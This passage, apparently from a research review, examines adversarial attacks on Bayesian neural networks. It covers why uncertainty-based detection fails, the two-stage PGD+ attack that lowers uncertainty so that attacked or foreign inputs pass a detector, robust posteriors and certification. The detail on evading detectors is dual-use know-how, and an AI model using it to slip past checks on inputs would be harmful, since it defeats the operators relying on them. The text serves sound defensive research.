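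An attack can escape detection by shifting the networks' scores without spreading them out. Suppose the scores for the correct class of a clean image have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The average probability of that class is then about 0.97, and the total uncertainty is 0.18 bits. If an attack moves the mean to −4 without changing the spread, the wrong class gets 0.97 and the uncertainty is again 0.18 bits, so no uncertainty threshold can separate the two images. If the attack also raises the standard deviation to 4, the wrong class gets 0.82 and the uncertainty rises to 0.68 bits, which a threshold could catch. Detection therefore requires the spread to grow a lot within the attack radius, but an attacker who follows the part of the gradient shared by all samples adds little to it.

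In selective prediction, the operator rejects every input whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Feng and colleagues measure how well this works with average selective accuracy. They mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images, reject the most uncertain images at rates from 0 to 99 per cent in steps of one point, and average the accuracy on the images that remain. If the model gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong, random rejection scores 50 per cent. They give the score as 87.5 per cent for a perfect detector and 12.5 per cent for one that rejects all the clean images first.

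The two extreme values are based on the assumption that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate, which is only roughly true. When a perfect detector rejects a share $r$ of all images, up to one half, the accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$. Averaging this over all rejection rates gives a best score of about 84.7 per cent, and the same calculation for the worst detector gives 15.3 per cent. Several of the scores that Feng and colleagues measured under attack are almost exactly 15.3 per cent.

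### Early evidence that uncertainty rises under attack

Rawat and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST with four approximate methods, including variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout but no MCMC. They attacked the networks with FGSM, correctly using the gradient of the prediction averaged over 100 samples. Accuracy fell quickly as the attack radius grew, while uncertainty rose by every measure they tried, much as it did under random noise. Adversarial images computed on a separate convolutional network also fooled the Bayesian networks and raised their uncertainty.

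FGSM is a poor test of this claim because its single step may well leave the image between classes, where the networks' predictions differ. An iterative attack can continue until the networks all give the same wrong answer. Rawat and colleagues also found that uncertainty does not always increase with distance from the data, since one of their networks classified some images of pure noise with high confidence.

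The most careful favourable study, *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018), used a toy problem. It took the two concentric spheres that Gal and Smith had discussed, in 500 dimensions, with 1,000 training points. The model was a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which can represent the true boundary exactly. Bekasov and Murray drew 1,000 posterior samples with slice sampling, an MCMC method. They then searched each sphere, with no limit on the distance from a starting point, for the point where the samples' average prediction gave the wrong class the highest probability.

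| Method | Average probability of the correct class, ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class found | Same points, new set of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable weights | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC with a better prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

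The model with the most probable weights misclassified fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary points, yet the search found a point where it gave the wrong class a probability near 1. The MCMC average was also wrong at its worst point, but it gave the wrong class a probability of only 0.558, so an operator could reject that answer. A second set of MCMC samples classified the same points correctly, which shows that the attack had exploited one particular set of samples. In contrast, the points that fooled one bootstrap ensemble fooled the next one almost equally.

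This search tests uncertainty as well as the label, because raising the probability of the wrong class above one half lowers the entropy. Bekasov and Murray also started the search with a numerically stable substitute for the true objective, which avoided the zero gradients that spoiled later experiments. The main limitation is the model, which has one weight per dimension, noise-free labels, and a posterior much simpler than a neural network's.

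Their results also show that high uncertainty alone does not reveal an attack. A Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the posterior at its peak, limited the highest probability of a wrong prediction to 0.499. But it gave ordinary points an average probability of 0.501, so its uncertainty was just as high for them. The posterior was flat around its peak, which made the fitted Gaussian far too wide.

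### Errors in the cats-and-dogs experiment

Smith and Gal then tested realistic photographs. They took an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new layer, and trained the new layer to tell cats from dogs. They averaged predictions over 20 random dropout passes. These samples shared all the convolutional layers and differed only in the final layer.

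Smith and Gal measured detection by the probability that a random attacked image has higher uncertainty than a random unattacked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under an iterative attack at a radius of 5 on the 255-level brightness scale, model uncertainty scored 0.728. Total uncertainty scored only 0.071, which means the network was usually more confident about attacked images than unattacked ones. Smith and Gal concluded that model uncertainty was the useful measure, but it scored only 0.557 against the one-step attack.

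Feng and colleagues found other errors in the code, besides the double softmax, that make these scores unreliable. The comparison set contained clean images and images with random noise, but the code clipped the noisy images to between 0 and 1 although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. This erased most of their content and left them nearly identical, with very little model uncertainty. Because each batch held only one kind of image, the batch-normalisation error could also make the network's output depend on the kind of image for reasons unrelated to the attack.

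The clipping error alone could account for the main result. If half of the comparison images were noisy and all of them had lower model uncertainty than any attacked image, a score of 0.728 would imply only 0.456 against the clean images, which is worse than guessing. This calculation is only an illustration, because Smith and Gal do not give the proportions of the mixture. The error could also explain why total uncertainty did so badly, if every posterior sample made uncertain predictions on the noisy images and they therefore had high data uncertainty.

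After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues found that selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images, and that model uncertainty was no better than total uncertainty. They do not report a corrected value for Smith and Gal's own score. Because gradients still partly vanished in a 40-step attack, they also tried a two-stage attack. They first attacked the network with dropout switched off, then started from the result and lowered the uncertainty of the dropout average. The two-stage attack reduced accuracy to 2 per cent and evaded the detector.

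Smith and Gal had not claimed that dropout was a convincing defence. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, to map an MNIST classifier's uncertainty in two dimensions. The map had holes where the classifier confidently labelled meaningless shapes as digits. Smith and Gal blamed these holes on the crude posterior approximation and expected better inference to help.

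### Attacking the label and then the uncertainty

PGD+, which Feng and colleagues designed for detectors, has two stages. The first is ordinary PGD for 40 steps, which raises the loss on the class that the model originally predicted. The second starts from the resulting image and takes 40 more steps to lower the total uncertainty of the average prediction $\bar p$:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(\bar p(x_t))\big)\Big)$$

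The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is still centred on the original image, so the second stage doesn't increase the allowed perturbation. The order matters because lowering the entropy of a clean image would usually just make the model more confident in the correct answer. After the first stage, the nearest confident prediction is usually a wrong one. The attacker never needs the true label, and in the reported trials PGD+ was stronger than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone or at a weighted sum of the two goals.

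They tested the detectors on the networks from their classification experiments, at the same radii (0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST). The table gives average selective accuracy.

| Data and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
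| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space variational inference | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |

Posterior uncertainty can be used to detect FGSM attacks, as Rawat and colleagues also found. Random rejection on MNIST would score between 51 and 71 per cent, depending on the method, because the model still classifies some images correctly after the attack. The measured scores are 18 to 29 points higher.

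PGD has the opposite effect on the variational methods and dropout, even though it targets only the label. Their scores fall far below 50 per cent, so they are usually less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones, and a stricter threshold discards clean images first. The second stage of PGD+ usually lowers the scores further, though not for dropout on MNIST.

Feng and colleagues write that all methods fail and come close to the minimum of 12.5 per cent, but HMC is an exception. It scored 60.2 per cent on MNIST, which is above random rejection but less than a third of the way from there to a perfect score, so its samples carried a little information about which images were attacked. On Fashion-MNIST, HMC scored 41.3 per cent, so using its uncertainty to detect attacks was worse than rejecting images at random, though still better than using that of the other methods.

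Papers continue to claim that uncertainty can reveal attacks, based on tests in which the attacks did not target the uncertainty. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty rises sharply when FGSM, PGD or a similar attack alters photographs of celebrities, and calls this a reliable signal for flagging unusual inputs. All three attacks target the label. Uncertainty can also fall under such attacks. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text and does not use posterior samples. Three strong attacks with 100 steps lowered both its accuracy and its uncertainty on most of 16 data sets.

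### Disguising inputs from another data set

Operators also use uncertainty to reject inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a shoe sent to a digit classifier. An attacker can get such an input accepted just by lowering the uncertainty, without changing the predicted class, because every class is wrong.

Feng and colleagues mixed each test set with an equal number of images from another data set, pairing MNIST with Fashion-MNIST in both directions. They used PGD to lower the uncertainty of only the foreign images.

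| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% | 77.6% | 45.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% | 77.1% | 21.4% |
| Variational inference | 83.9% | 18.0% | 75.3% | 16.8% |
| Function-space variational inference | 84.1% | 15.5% | 76.8% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, the MNIST detectors scored close to the best possible 84.7 per cent or so. Under attack, function-space variational inference fell to the worst possible score, and the detector rejected practically every digit before it rejected any clothing. The three methods tested on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign images, also ended at 15.2 to 15.3 per cent. HMC again did best, but it was still slightly worse than random rejection.

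### Steering the whole prediction

PGD+ pushes uncertainty as low as it can. Arce and colleagues let the attacker choose a precise goal instead. In their first attack, the attacker picks a quantity $g(x,y)$ that depends on the input and the outcome, and a target value $G^*$ for its posterior average $\mu(x)$. The attack minimises the squared gap, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x\big(\mu(x)-G^*\big)^2=2\big(\mu(x)-G^*\big)\,\nabla_x\mu(x)$$

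$$\nabla_x\mu(x)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_x g(x,y)+g(x,y)\,\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]$$

Here the average runs over posterior samples $\theta$ and over outcomes $y$ drawn from each sampled model. The logarithm term appears because changing the input also changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Both factors of the gradient are averages, so the attacker can estimate each from samples. Using the same samples for both would correlate the errors of the two estimates and bias their product, so Arce and colleagues draw a separate set for each factor, which makes the gradient estimate correct on average.

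Their second attack moves the entire predictive distribution towards a target distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the unbiased ratio estimate described earlier. Both attacks need only samples from the posterior and the gradient of each sampled model, not a formula for the posterior, so they apply to both MCMC and variational inference.

In one example, a winery misreports the chemical measurements of a wine to a rating agency. The agency predicts quality with the small network sampled by NUTS, and the bottle's value rises steeply with quality. Honest measurements give an expected value of about 1.4, and the winery wants 3. Changing the measurements by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 was enough to reach this target, while a one-step attack modelled on FGSM needed a larger change and was less stable. The same method moved the predictions of ordinary Bayesian linear regressions.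 On California house prices, a change of 0.2 reduced the typical distance to the attacker's target from 2.27 to 0.36.

Linear regression also shows when an attacker can change uncertainty at all. With known noise variance $\sigma^2$ and posterior covariance $\Lambda^{-1}$ for the coefficients, the variance of the prediction is

$$x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x+\sigma^2$$

The attacker can change the part of the variance that comes from model uncertainty, but not the part that comes from noise. With plenty of data, model uncertainty is tiny, so changing the input has little effect on the variance. In a test with only ten training points, Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple the variance at a point near the data, and even a change of length 1 was not enough. With 1,000 training points but two input variables whose correlation was 0.98, the attack did raise the variance, because the data hardly constrained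 one combination of the coefficients. It also shifted the mean, which the attacker had wanted to keep fixed.

The classification experiment used a variational network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST. The images from outside the training distribution came from notMNIST, a collection of letters from A to J in the same format. Without an attack, the network's predictions had low entropy for digits and mostly high entropy for letters. An attack within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 raised the entropy for digits so much that the network became nearly useless for telling them from letters. Lowering the entropy for letters was harder, but an attack within the same distance still nearly erased the difference in entropy between the two groups.

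A distance of 0.5 is small for an image with 784 pixels. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel by 0.018, while Feng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3. Results from a network this small are weak evidence about larger classifiers, but the experiment shows two separate threats. An attacker can lower uncertainty so that bad inputs are accepted, or raise it to overwhelm the operator with false alarms. Raising it is probably easier because the attacker only has to move the image to where the networks disagree, rather than make them agree on an answer.

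### Attackers with partial knowledge

An attacker without the operator's samples can attack an average over several plausible models, weighted by how likely each is. This requires only one more random draw per step, to choose the model. Arce and colleagues tested simpler cases on the wine network, with the target value of 3 and a distance of 0.5. An attacker who had the training data but used a different architecture did almost as well as one with full knowledge. The table gives the remaining distance from the target, which was about 1.6 before the attack.

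| What the attacker lacked | Remaining distance |
|---|---|
| The four least predictive of the 11 measurements | 0.43 |
| Two thirds of the training data | 0.73 |
| The four most predictive measurements | 1.36 |

Attacks on the full predictive distribution also transferred well, except when the attacker had only the least predictive measurements. In a simpler model, a linear regression with two inputs, the attacker used a different prior and a different training set from the same source. The attack could still shift the mean, though less effectively at larger distances, but every attempt to raise the uncertainty failed.

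This may be because $\Lambda^{-1}$ depends on which directions a particular training set covers badly, while the mean depends mostly on the relationship that all such sets share. If the same holds for neural networks, an attacker without the operator's data would find the uncertainty harder to manipulate than the label. Feng and colleagues leave transfer attacks on Bayesian networks to future work.

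### Whether better sampling improves detection

HMC had the highest selective accuracy in every test with an iterative attack, often by 20 points or more. In robust accuracy, by contrast, it was no better than an ordinary network. HMC's lower confidence on clean images does not alone explain its advantage in selective accuracy, which depends only on how a model ranks the images by confidence. Lowering confidence by the same amount on every image would leave that ranking unchanged.

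Other results suggest that covering more of the posterior helps detect attacks. Gal and Smith compared one dropout network with an ensemble of five on photographs of cats and dogs, under an iterative attack. The detection score was 0.63 for the single network and 0.77 for the ensemble, or 0.61 and 0.74 when they counted only the images whose predicted label the attack had changed. If this experiment shared code with Smith and Gal's, it may have the same errors.

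But a better approximation of the posterior does not always make a model more robust. Function-space variational inference, which Feng and colleagues describe as the best of the approximate methods, had the lowest MNIST score under PGD+. They say it was more robust than the other two on the larger networks, but on CIFAR-10 the three scored between 19.7 and 20.1 per cent, a difference within the measurement error. In the sphere experiment, a richer variational family fitted the posterior better but raised the wrong probability from 0.606 to 0.678. Changing the prior had a larger effect. Bekasov and Murray assumed that the weights were similar to one another, as they must be for a spherical boundary, and this lowered the worst probability under MCMC from 0.558 to 0.341 while making the model more confident on ordinary points.

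The HMC results also have gaps. The chain may have been very short, and the attacker probably used the same 100 samples as the detector. The sphere experiment suggests that fresh samples could expose some attacks that the original samples miss, but nobody has tried this with a neural network. The detection table omits ordinary networks and deep ensembles, although an operator could threshold their entropy too. It is therefore unclear how much of HMC's advantage comes from posterior sampling.

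Even a much better sampler would only reveal attacks that make the samples disagree. According to Feng and colleagues, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can defeat both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier, the kind of model that Bayesian networks approach as they become very wide. Feng and colleagues also cite Florian Tramèr's proof that a strong detector could in principle be turned into a robust classifier, though doing so takes an impractical amount of computation. A claim that posterior samples reliably expose attacks therefore needs evidence as strong as a claim that the samples resist attacks.

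## Building robustness into the posterior

Some researchers accept that posterior sampling alone does not stop an attacker and propose sampling from a different posterior. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote that attacks easily fool Bayesian neural networks trained with practical methods on real data. Three of them, Wicker, Laurenti and Patane, had helped prove the vanishing-gradient theorem the year before.

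The standard likelihood depends only on how a network classifies the training inputs. A network that fails a short distance from every training input can therefore have as high a posterior density as a robust one. If the likelihood also rewarded correct answers throughout the attack radius, robust networks would have higher density and a sampler would find more of them.

### Adversarial training

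Adversarial training is the standard way to make a single network robust. It minimises the loss on the worst input within the attack radius of each training input, instead of the loss on the training input itself:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(x_i',y_i;\theta)$$

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. The training program attacks the current network on each minibatch, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their original labels. Feng and colleagues say that after nearly a decade of research, only defences trained this way have withstood attacks at standard radii.

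Any Bayesian defence that trains on attacked images therefore needs to be compared with an ordinary network trained on equally strong attacks. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the posterior added any robustness.

### Attackers that sample

Ye and Zhu gave both the learner and the attacker a probability distribution in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018). Their method is a Gibbs sampler, an MCMC method that updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. It alternates between drawing weights $\theta$ for the current attacked data set $\tilde D$ and drawing a new attacked data set for the current weights:

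$$p(\theta\mid\tilde D)\propto p(\theta)\,e^{-L(\tilde D;\theta)},\qquad p(\tilde D\mid\theta,D)\propto e^{\,L(\tilde D;\theta)-\alpha\,c(\tilde D,D)}$$

Here $L$ is the total loss, $c$ measures how far the attacked data are from the real data $D$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that distance constrains the attacker. The learner favours weights with a low loss, and the attacker favours data with a high one. Wicker and colleagues object that an attacker who samples does not represent the worst case.

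A more basic problem is that the two rules contradict each other, as *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) proves. If both rules came from one joint distribution over weights and data, that distribution would have to favour low-loss pairs to match the learner's rule. With the weights fixed, it would then also favour low-loss data, but Ye and Zhu's attacker favours high-loss data. The rules could agree only if the loss were the sum of a term for the weights and a separate term for the data, and a model with such a loss would learn nothing. The sampler therefore does not target a valid posterior. Arce and colleagues add that this criticism does not concern how well the method works in practice.

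Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, kept the random attacker but went back to training a single network. Their attacker draws a change $\xi$ from within the attack radius with density proportional to

$$\exp\big(\beta\,\mathcal L(x+\xi,y;\theta)\big)$$

At $\beta=0$ every change within the radius is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the attacker's distribution concentrates on the changes with the highest loss. If two changes give losses of 1 and 2, the second is 2.7 times as likely at $\beta=1$ and 22,000 times as likely at $\beta=10$. Training minimises the average loss under this distribution, so it approaches ordinary adversarial training as $\beta$ grows.

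Ding and colleagues approximate the distribution by moving a set of candidate changes with Langevin dynamics, the process behind SGLD, while gradient descent updates the weights. They prove that an idealised version with infinitely many candidates converges, but only under a convexity assumption that they call unrealistic for deep learning.

### Attacked inputs in variational training

Variational inference fits a distribution $q(\theta)$ by maximising the average log-likelihood minus the distance from the prior. Adv-BNN, the 2018 method that Zimmermann later broke with a stronger attack, keeps this objective but replaces each training input $x_i$ with an attacked version $x_i'$:

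$$\mathbb E_{q}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

The program generates new attacked inputs during training, and Feng and colleagues say the method also adds a regularisation term. They doubt that any of the robustness remaining after Zimmermann's attack comes from the Bayesian part. They also describe a 2021 study in which Uchendu and colleagues trained Bayesian networks directly on attacked examples and found only small improvements.

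Doan and colleagues (2022) observed that this kind of training may cause mode collapse, in which the fitted distribution covers only one of the posterior's modes. If that happens, the sampled networks share most of their weaknesses, so averaging them has little effect. According to Feng and colleagues, Doan and colleagues' remedy still trains on attacked inputs but adds an objective based on information gain, a term that usually means the mutual information Gal and Smith used to measure disagreement between samples.

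### A likelihood for the worst case

Wicker and colleagues changed the likelihood instead of the data. Their robust likelihood is the lowest probability that a network gives to the true label within a radius $r$, averaged over a distribution of radii that the user chooses:

$$p_{\mathrm{rob}}(y\mid x,\theta)=\mathbb E_{r}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|\le r}p(y\mid x',\theta)\Big]$$

If $r$ is always zero, this is the standard likelihood. In a simple version, $r$ is zero with probability $\lambda$ and equals a fixed attack radius otherwise, so the likelihood is a weighted average of the clean and worst-case probabilities.

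This average limits the influence of any single image. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and a network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image but 0.001 at the worst point. The robust likelihood is 0.45, which corresponds to a loss of 0.80. Averaging the two losses, as adversarial training often does, would give 3.5. The extra loss for a vulnerable image cannot exceed $-\log\lambda$, or 0.69 here, but over thousands of training images this capped penalty still changes the posterior greatly.

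Finding the exact minimum is intractable for large networks, so Wicker and colleagues use a lower bound from interval bound propagation. The method represents the allowed inputs as a box with midpoints $m$ and half-widths $u$. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns them into

$$m\leftarrow Wm+b,\qquad u\leftarrow|W|\,u$$

For example, take two inputs of $0.5\pm0.1$ and $0.2\pm0.1$ with weights 2 and −1 and no bias. The output is $0.8\pm0.3$, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the method combines the lowest possible score for the true class with the highest possible scores for the others. These extremes may not all occur for the same input, so the bound is safe but often loose.

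Using this bound in training, Wicker and colleagues certified robust accuracies of up to 75 per cent on MNIST and 73 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, both at a radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 they certified up to 50 per cent at 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius. Changing the likelihood from the standard one doubled the largest radius they could certify. But researchers had already used interval bounds to train ordinary networks, and these figures do not separate the effect of the posterior from that of the training method.

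The same paper also measured robust accuracy with gradient attacks, but errors in its attack code make those results less reliable. Feng and colleagues estimate that its HMC result on Fashion-MNIST should be around 6 per cent rather than 40, but they have not published a detailed re-run. The corrected figure is close to what they measured for their own HMC networks, which had no robust training.

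The correction does not affect the certified results, because interval bounds do not use attack gradients. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and attacked accuracy is an upper bound. The certified 73 per cent and the attacked 6 per cent therefore cannot both be right for the same network at the same radius. They probably come from networks with different inference methods or likelihoods.

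### An explicit model of the attacker

Arce and colleagues, who had earlier attacked Bayesian models, describe the attacker by a channel $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, a probability distribution over the altered input $x'$ that a clean input $x$ might become. It can depend on the weights $\theta$ because the attacker may know them. The channel can be plain noise, PGD with random settings, a mixture of several attacks, or a second network that learns to attack.

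Their first defence acts during training. It assumes that each label depends on an unseen altered input, and averages over what that input might have been:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E_{x_i'\mid x_i,\theta}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big]$$

If the channel always produces the worst input and the user keeps only the most probable weights, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training with a penalty from the prior. Arce and colleagues approximate the posterior by variational inference. They also move the logarithm inside the average over attacks, which gives a lower bound that is easier to optimise.

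The second defence leaves training unchanged. It compares each input with stored training images, estimates how likely the attacker would have been to turn each stored image into that input, and averages the network's predictions for the stored images, weighted by these likelihoods. An adaptive version also gives more weight to the posterior samples that best explain the altered input. On MNIST this raised the time per prediction from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds, with only five posterior samples and 100 stored images. The training defence roughly doubled training time but did not slow prediction.

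The main experiment used a small convolutional network on MNIST and limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2, which is 0.07 per pixel if the change is spread evenly over the image.

| Defence | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
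| Mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% |
| Learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% |
| Working backwards, adaptive version | 89% | 83% | 81% |

The models in the middle four rows trained on both clean and altered images. Training only on attacked images lowered accuracy on clean images to 84 per cent with noisy one-step attacks and 59 per cent with the learned attacker. The mixture defence was more robust than one might expect from training on one-step attacks with a length of only 1.

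Arce and colleagues credit the random channel for the large gap between conventional adversarial training and their own methods. But they trained their conventional baseline only on one-step attacks, although adversarial training normally uses PGD. Its accuracy of 87 per cent on clean digits, 9 points below the undefended network's, suggests it was also poorly tuned. The noise may have helped for reasons unrelated to Bayesian inference, since Ding and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Wong and colleagues that one-step training with a random starting point works as well as training with PGD.

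Every network in the table was a variational Bayesian network, so the table compares only ways of training such networks. It does not show whether a Bayesian network is more robust than a single network trained on the same attacks. Arce and colleagues also did not test any MCMC samplers.

They also used an attack called PGD+. Feng and colleagues' version lowers the model's uncertainty after changing the label, but the second half of this one raises it, which seems to undo some of the damage. The undefended network scored 53 per cent under this PGD+, compared with 6 per cent under PGD. The results therefore don't show that these defences would resist an attacker who tries to lower the model's uncertainty.

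The defences also worked for regression. On the wine-quality data, PGD raised the typical error of an undefended network from 0.75 to 15.2 points. Training with the learned attacker kept the error under attack to 0.90, up from 0.79 without an attack, compared with 6.5 under attack for conventional adversarial training.

### Whether the result is still a posterior

Feng and colleagues object that these methods are no longer Bayesian inference in the original model. Maximising the standard variational objective is equivalent to finding the member of the chosen family closest to the posterior given the real data. This is no longer true once attacked inputs replace the real ones, and the fitted distribution does not approximate the original posterior. They make the same objection to the robust likelihood, which they say may look like approximate Bayesian inference but is not.

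One can reply that a posterior always depends on a model, and that a model with an explicit attacker has a different but equally legitimate posterior. This argument works better for the robust likelihood than for Adv-BNN. With the robust likelihood, the worst input depends only on the weights of one network, so every weight setting has a fixed potential energy. HMC can therefore sample from the resulting distribution as usual, including the acceptance step. In Adv-BNN, the attacked inputs change as the fitted distribution $q$ changes, so the method has no obvious fixed posterior to approximate.

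Even the robust likelihood is not quite a probability model, because its values need not add up to 1 over the possible labels, although Wicker and colleagues call it a well-defined probability. Suppose a network's probability for "cat" ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 within the attack radius, so its probability for "dog" ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. The worst cases are 0.4 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", which add up to 0.5. The shortfall from 1 varies with the weights, so it does not cancel when Bayes' rule normalises the posterior.

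The formula of Arce and colleagues avoids this problem as long as the channel does not depend on the label. In their experiments, however, the learned attacker takes the true label as an input, so the probabilities may not add up to 1 there either. Their training model also assumes that labels come from altered images, whereas people labelled the real training images before anyone altered them. The defence that works backwards more realistically assumes that the label depends on the clean image.

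Generalised Bayesian inference offers a cleaner justification for building robustness into the posterior. It keeps the form of Bayes' rule but replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss the user chooses, so the loss doesn't have to correspond to a normalised probability distribution over the data. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* takes this approach for linear models, using the loss under attack. It also bounds the error on new data, including for attackers whose perturbation radius differs from the one used in training.

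Feng and colleagues are right that a robust posterior does not approximate the standard one, but this is a reason to interpret it differently rather than reject it as a defence. In practice, the uncertainty estimate suffers. Disagreement between samples from the standard posterior reflects what the data leave undetermined, but under a robust posterior it also depends on the attacker the modeller assumed, so users would have to check its calibration separately. Feng and colleagues note that earlier work on Bayesian adversarial training tested only accuracy, not attacks on the uncertainty.

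### Certificates for sampled networks

A certificate proves that no input within a given radius changes the answer, whatever the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2025) defines two properties to certify. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is correct on every input within the radius. Decision robustness concerns the average prediction, which operators normally use.

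Their method for the first property covers part of weight space with boxes:

1. Draw a posterior sample and build a box around it by letting every weight vary within a margin.
2. Propagate the box of weights and the box of allowed inputs through the network together. Each product of a weight and a signal takes its extreme values at the ends of the two intervals, so checking four combinations is enough.
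3. Keep the box if every possible output gives the correct class.
4. Repeat, then add up the posterior probability of all the boxes kept, allowing for any overlap.

The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on probabilistic robustness. For a variational posterior with independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is the product of one interval probability per weight, which is easy to calculate. But with many weights, this product is tiny unless the box is wide. An MNIST network with 100 hidden units has about 79,500 weights. A box centred on the posterior mean has to extend about 4.4 standard deviations in each direction to contain half the probability, and one that extends only two contains less than $10^{-1600}$. The method therefore works only if the posterior is narrow enough for a whole range of networks to be safe. This fits Wicker and colleagues' observation that the variational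 method with the lowest certified values probably had the widest posterior.

HMC produces a list of samples instead of a formula for the density, so the margin shrinks to zero and each box contains a single network. If the list has 100 networks and 80 pass the check, the certified value is 0.8. This guarantee covers only the stored networks. Extending it to the rest of the posterior would require a statistical argument like that of Cardelli and colleagues, which assumes independent samples.

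For decision robustness, the method keeps every box $J_i$, safe or not, and averages the lowest probabilities of the correct class $y$:

$$\sum_i P(J_i)\,\min_{x'\in T,\;\theta\in J_i}p(y\mid x',\theta)$$

Here $T$ is the set of allowed inputs and $P(J_i)$ is the posterior probability of the box. The formula counts any probability outside the boxes as zero, which is the worst case. It also assumes the attacker can choose a different input for each box, although a real attacker has to fool all the networks with one input. Suppose one network's probability for the correct class falls to 0.3 when a pixel brightens and rises to 0.95 when it darkens, while a second network does the reverse. The average is 0.625 in both cases, but the certified value is 0.3. The certificate therefore does not count cancellation between samples, which the vanishing-gradient theorem depends on, and relies only on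 the robustness of the individual samples.

Wicker and colleagues compared HMC with a variational method on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, using one hidden layer of 125 units. HMC needed many more samples for a useful bound because each sample covers only a small, fixed share of the probability. With the robust likelihood, one box around a variational sample was enough to certify a probabilistic robustness of 0.8. The HMC networks were therefore harder to certify, but this does not mean they were easier to attack.

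The radii depend heavily on the likelihood. On MNIST with one hidden layer of 100 units, the robust likelihood gave useful bounds even at a radius of 0.1. With the standard likelihood, Wicker and colleagues report only low values at 0.001 in one experiment. In another, they certified values over 0.7 for networks with one hidden layer, apparently at the same radius. Depth weakened the bounds more than width did. With the robust likelihood and a radius of 0.03, the bounds weakened only once wide networks reached three layers.

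Larger images were harder to certify. For chest X-rays, a four-layer convolutional network still had useful certificates at 128 by 128 pixels, though they weakened as the resolution increased. On a three-class set of traffic signs, the method certified a network with 96 per cent test accuracy up to a radius of only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of a step on the 256-level brightness scale.

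The method can also certify uncertainty by bounding the average prediction from above. Wicker and colleagues called an input safely uncertain if no change within the radius could raise any class's probability to 0.8. They proved this at very small radii for many handwritten digits shown to the X-ray classifier, but for far fewer pictures of clothing. They could not certify uncertainty at 224 by 224 pixels. An operator could use this certificate against attackers who disguise foreign inputs, but the certified radii are far below the 0.1 to 0.3 at which Feng and colleagues defeated uncertainty-based detection.
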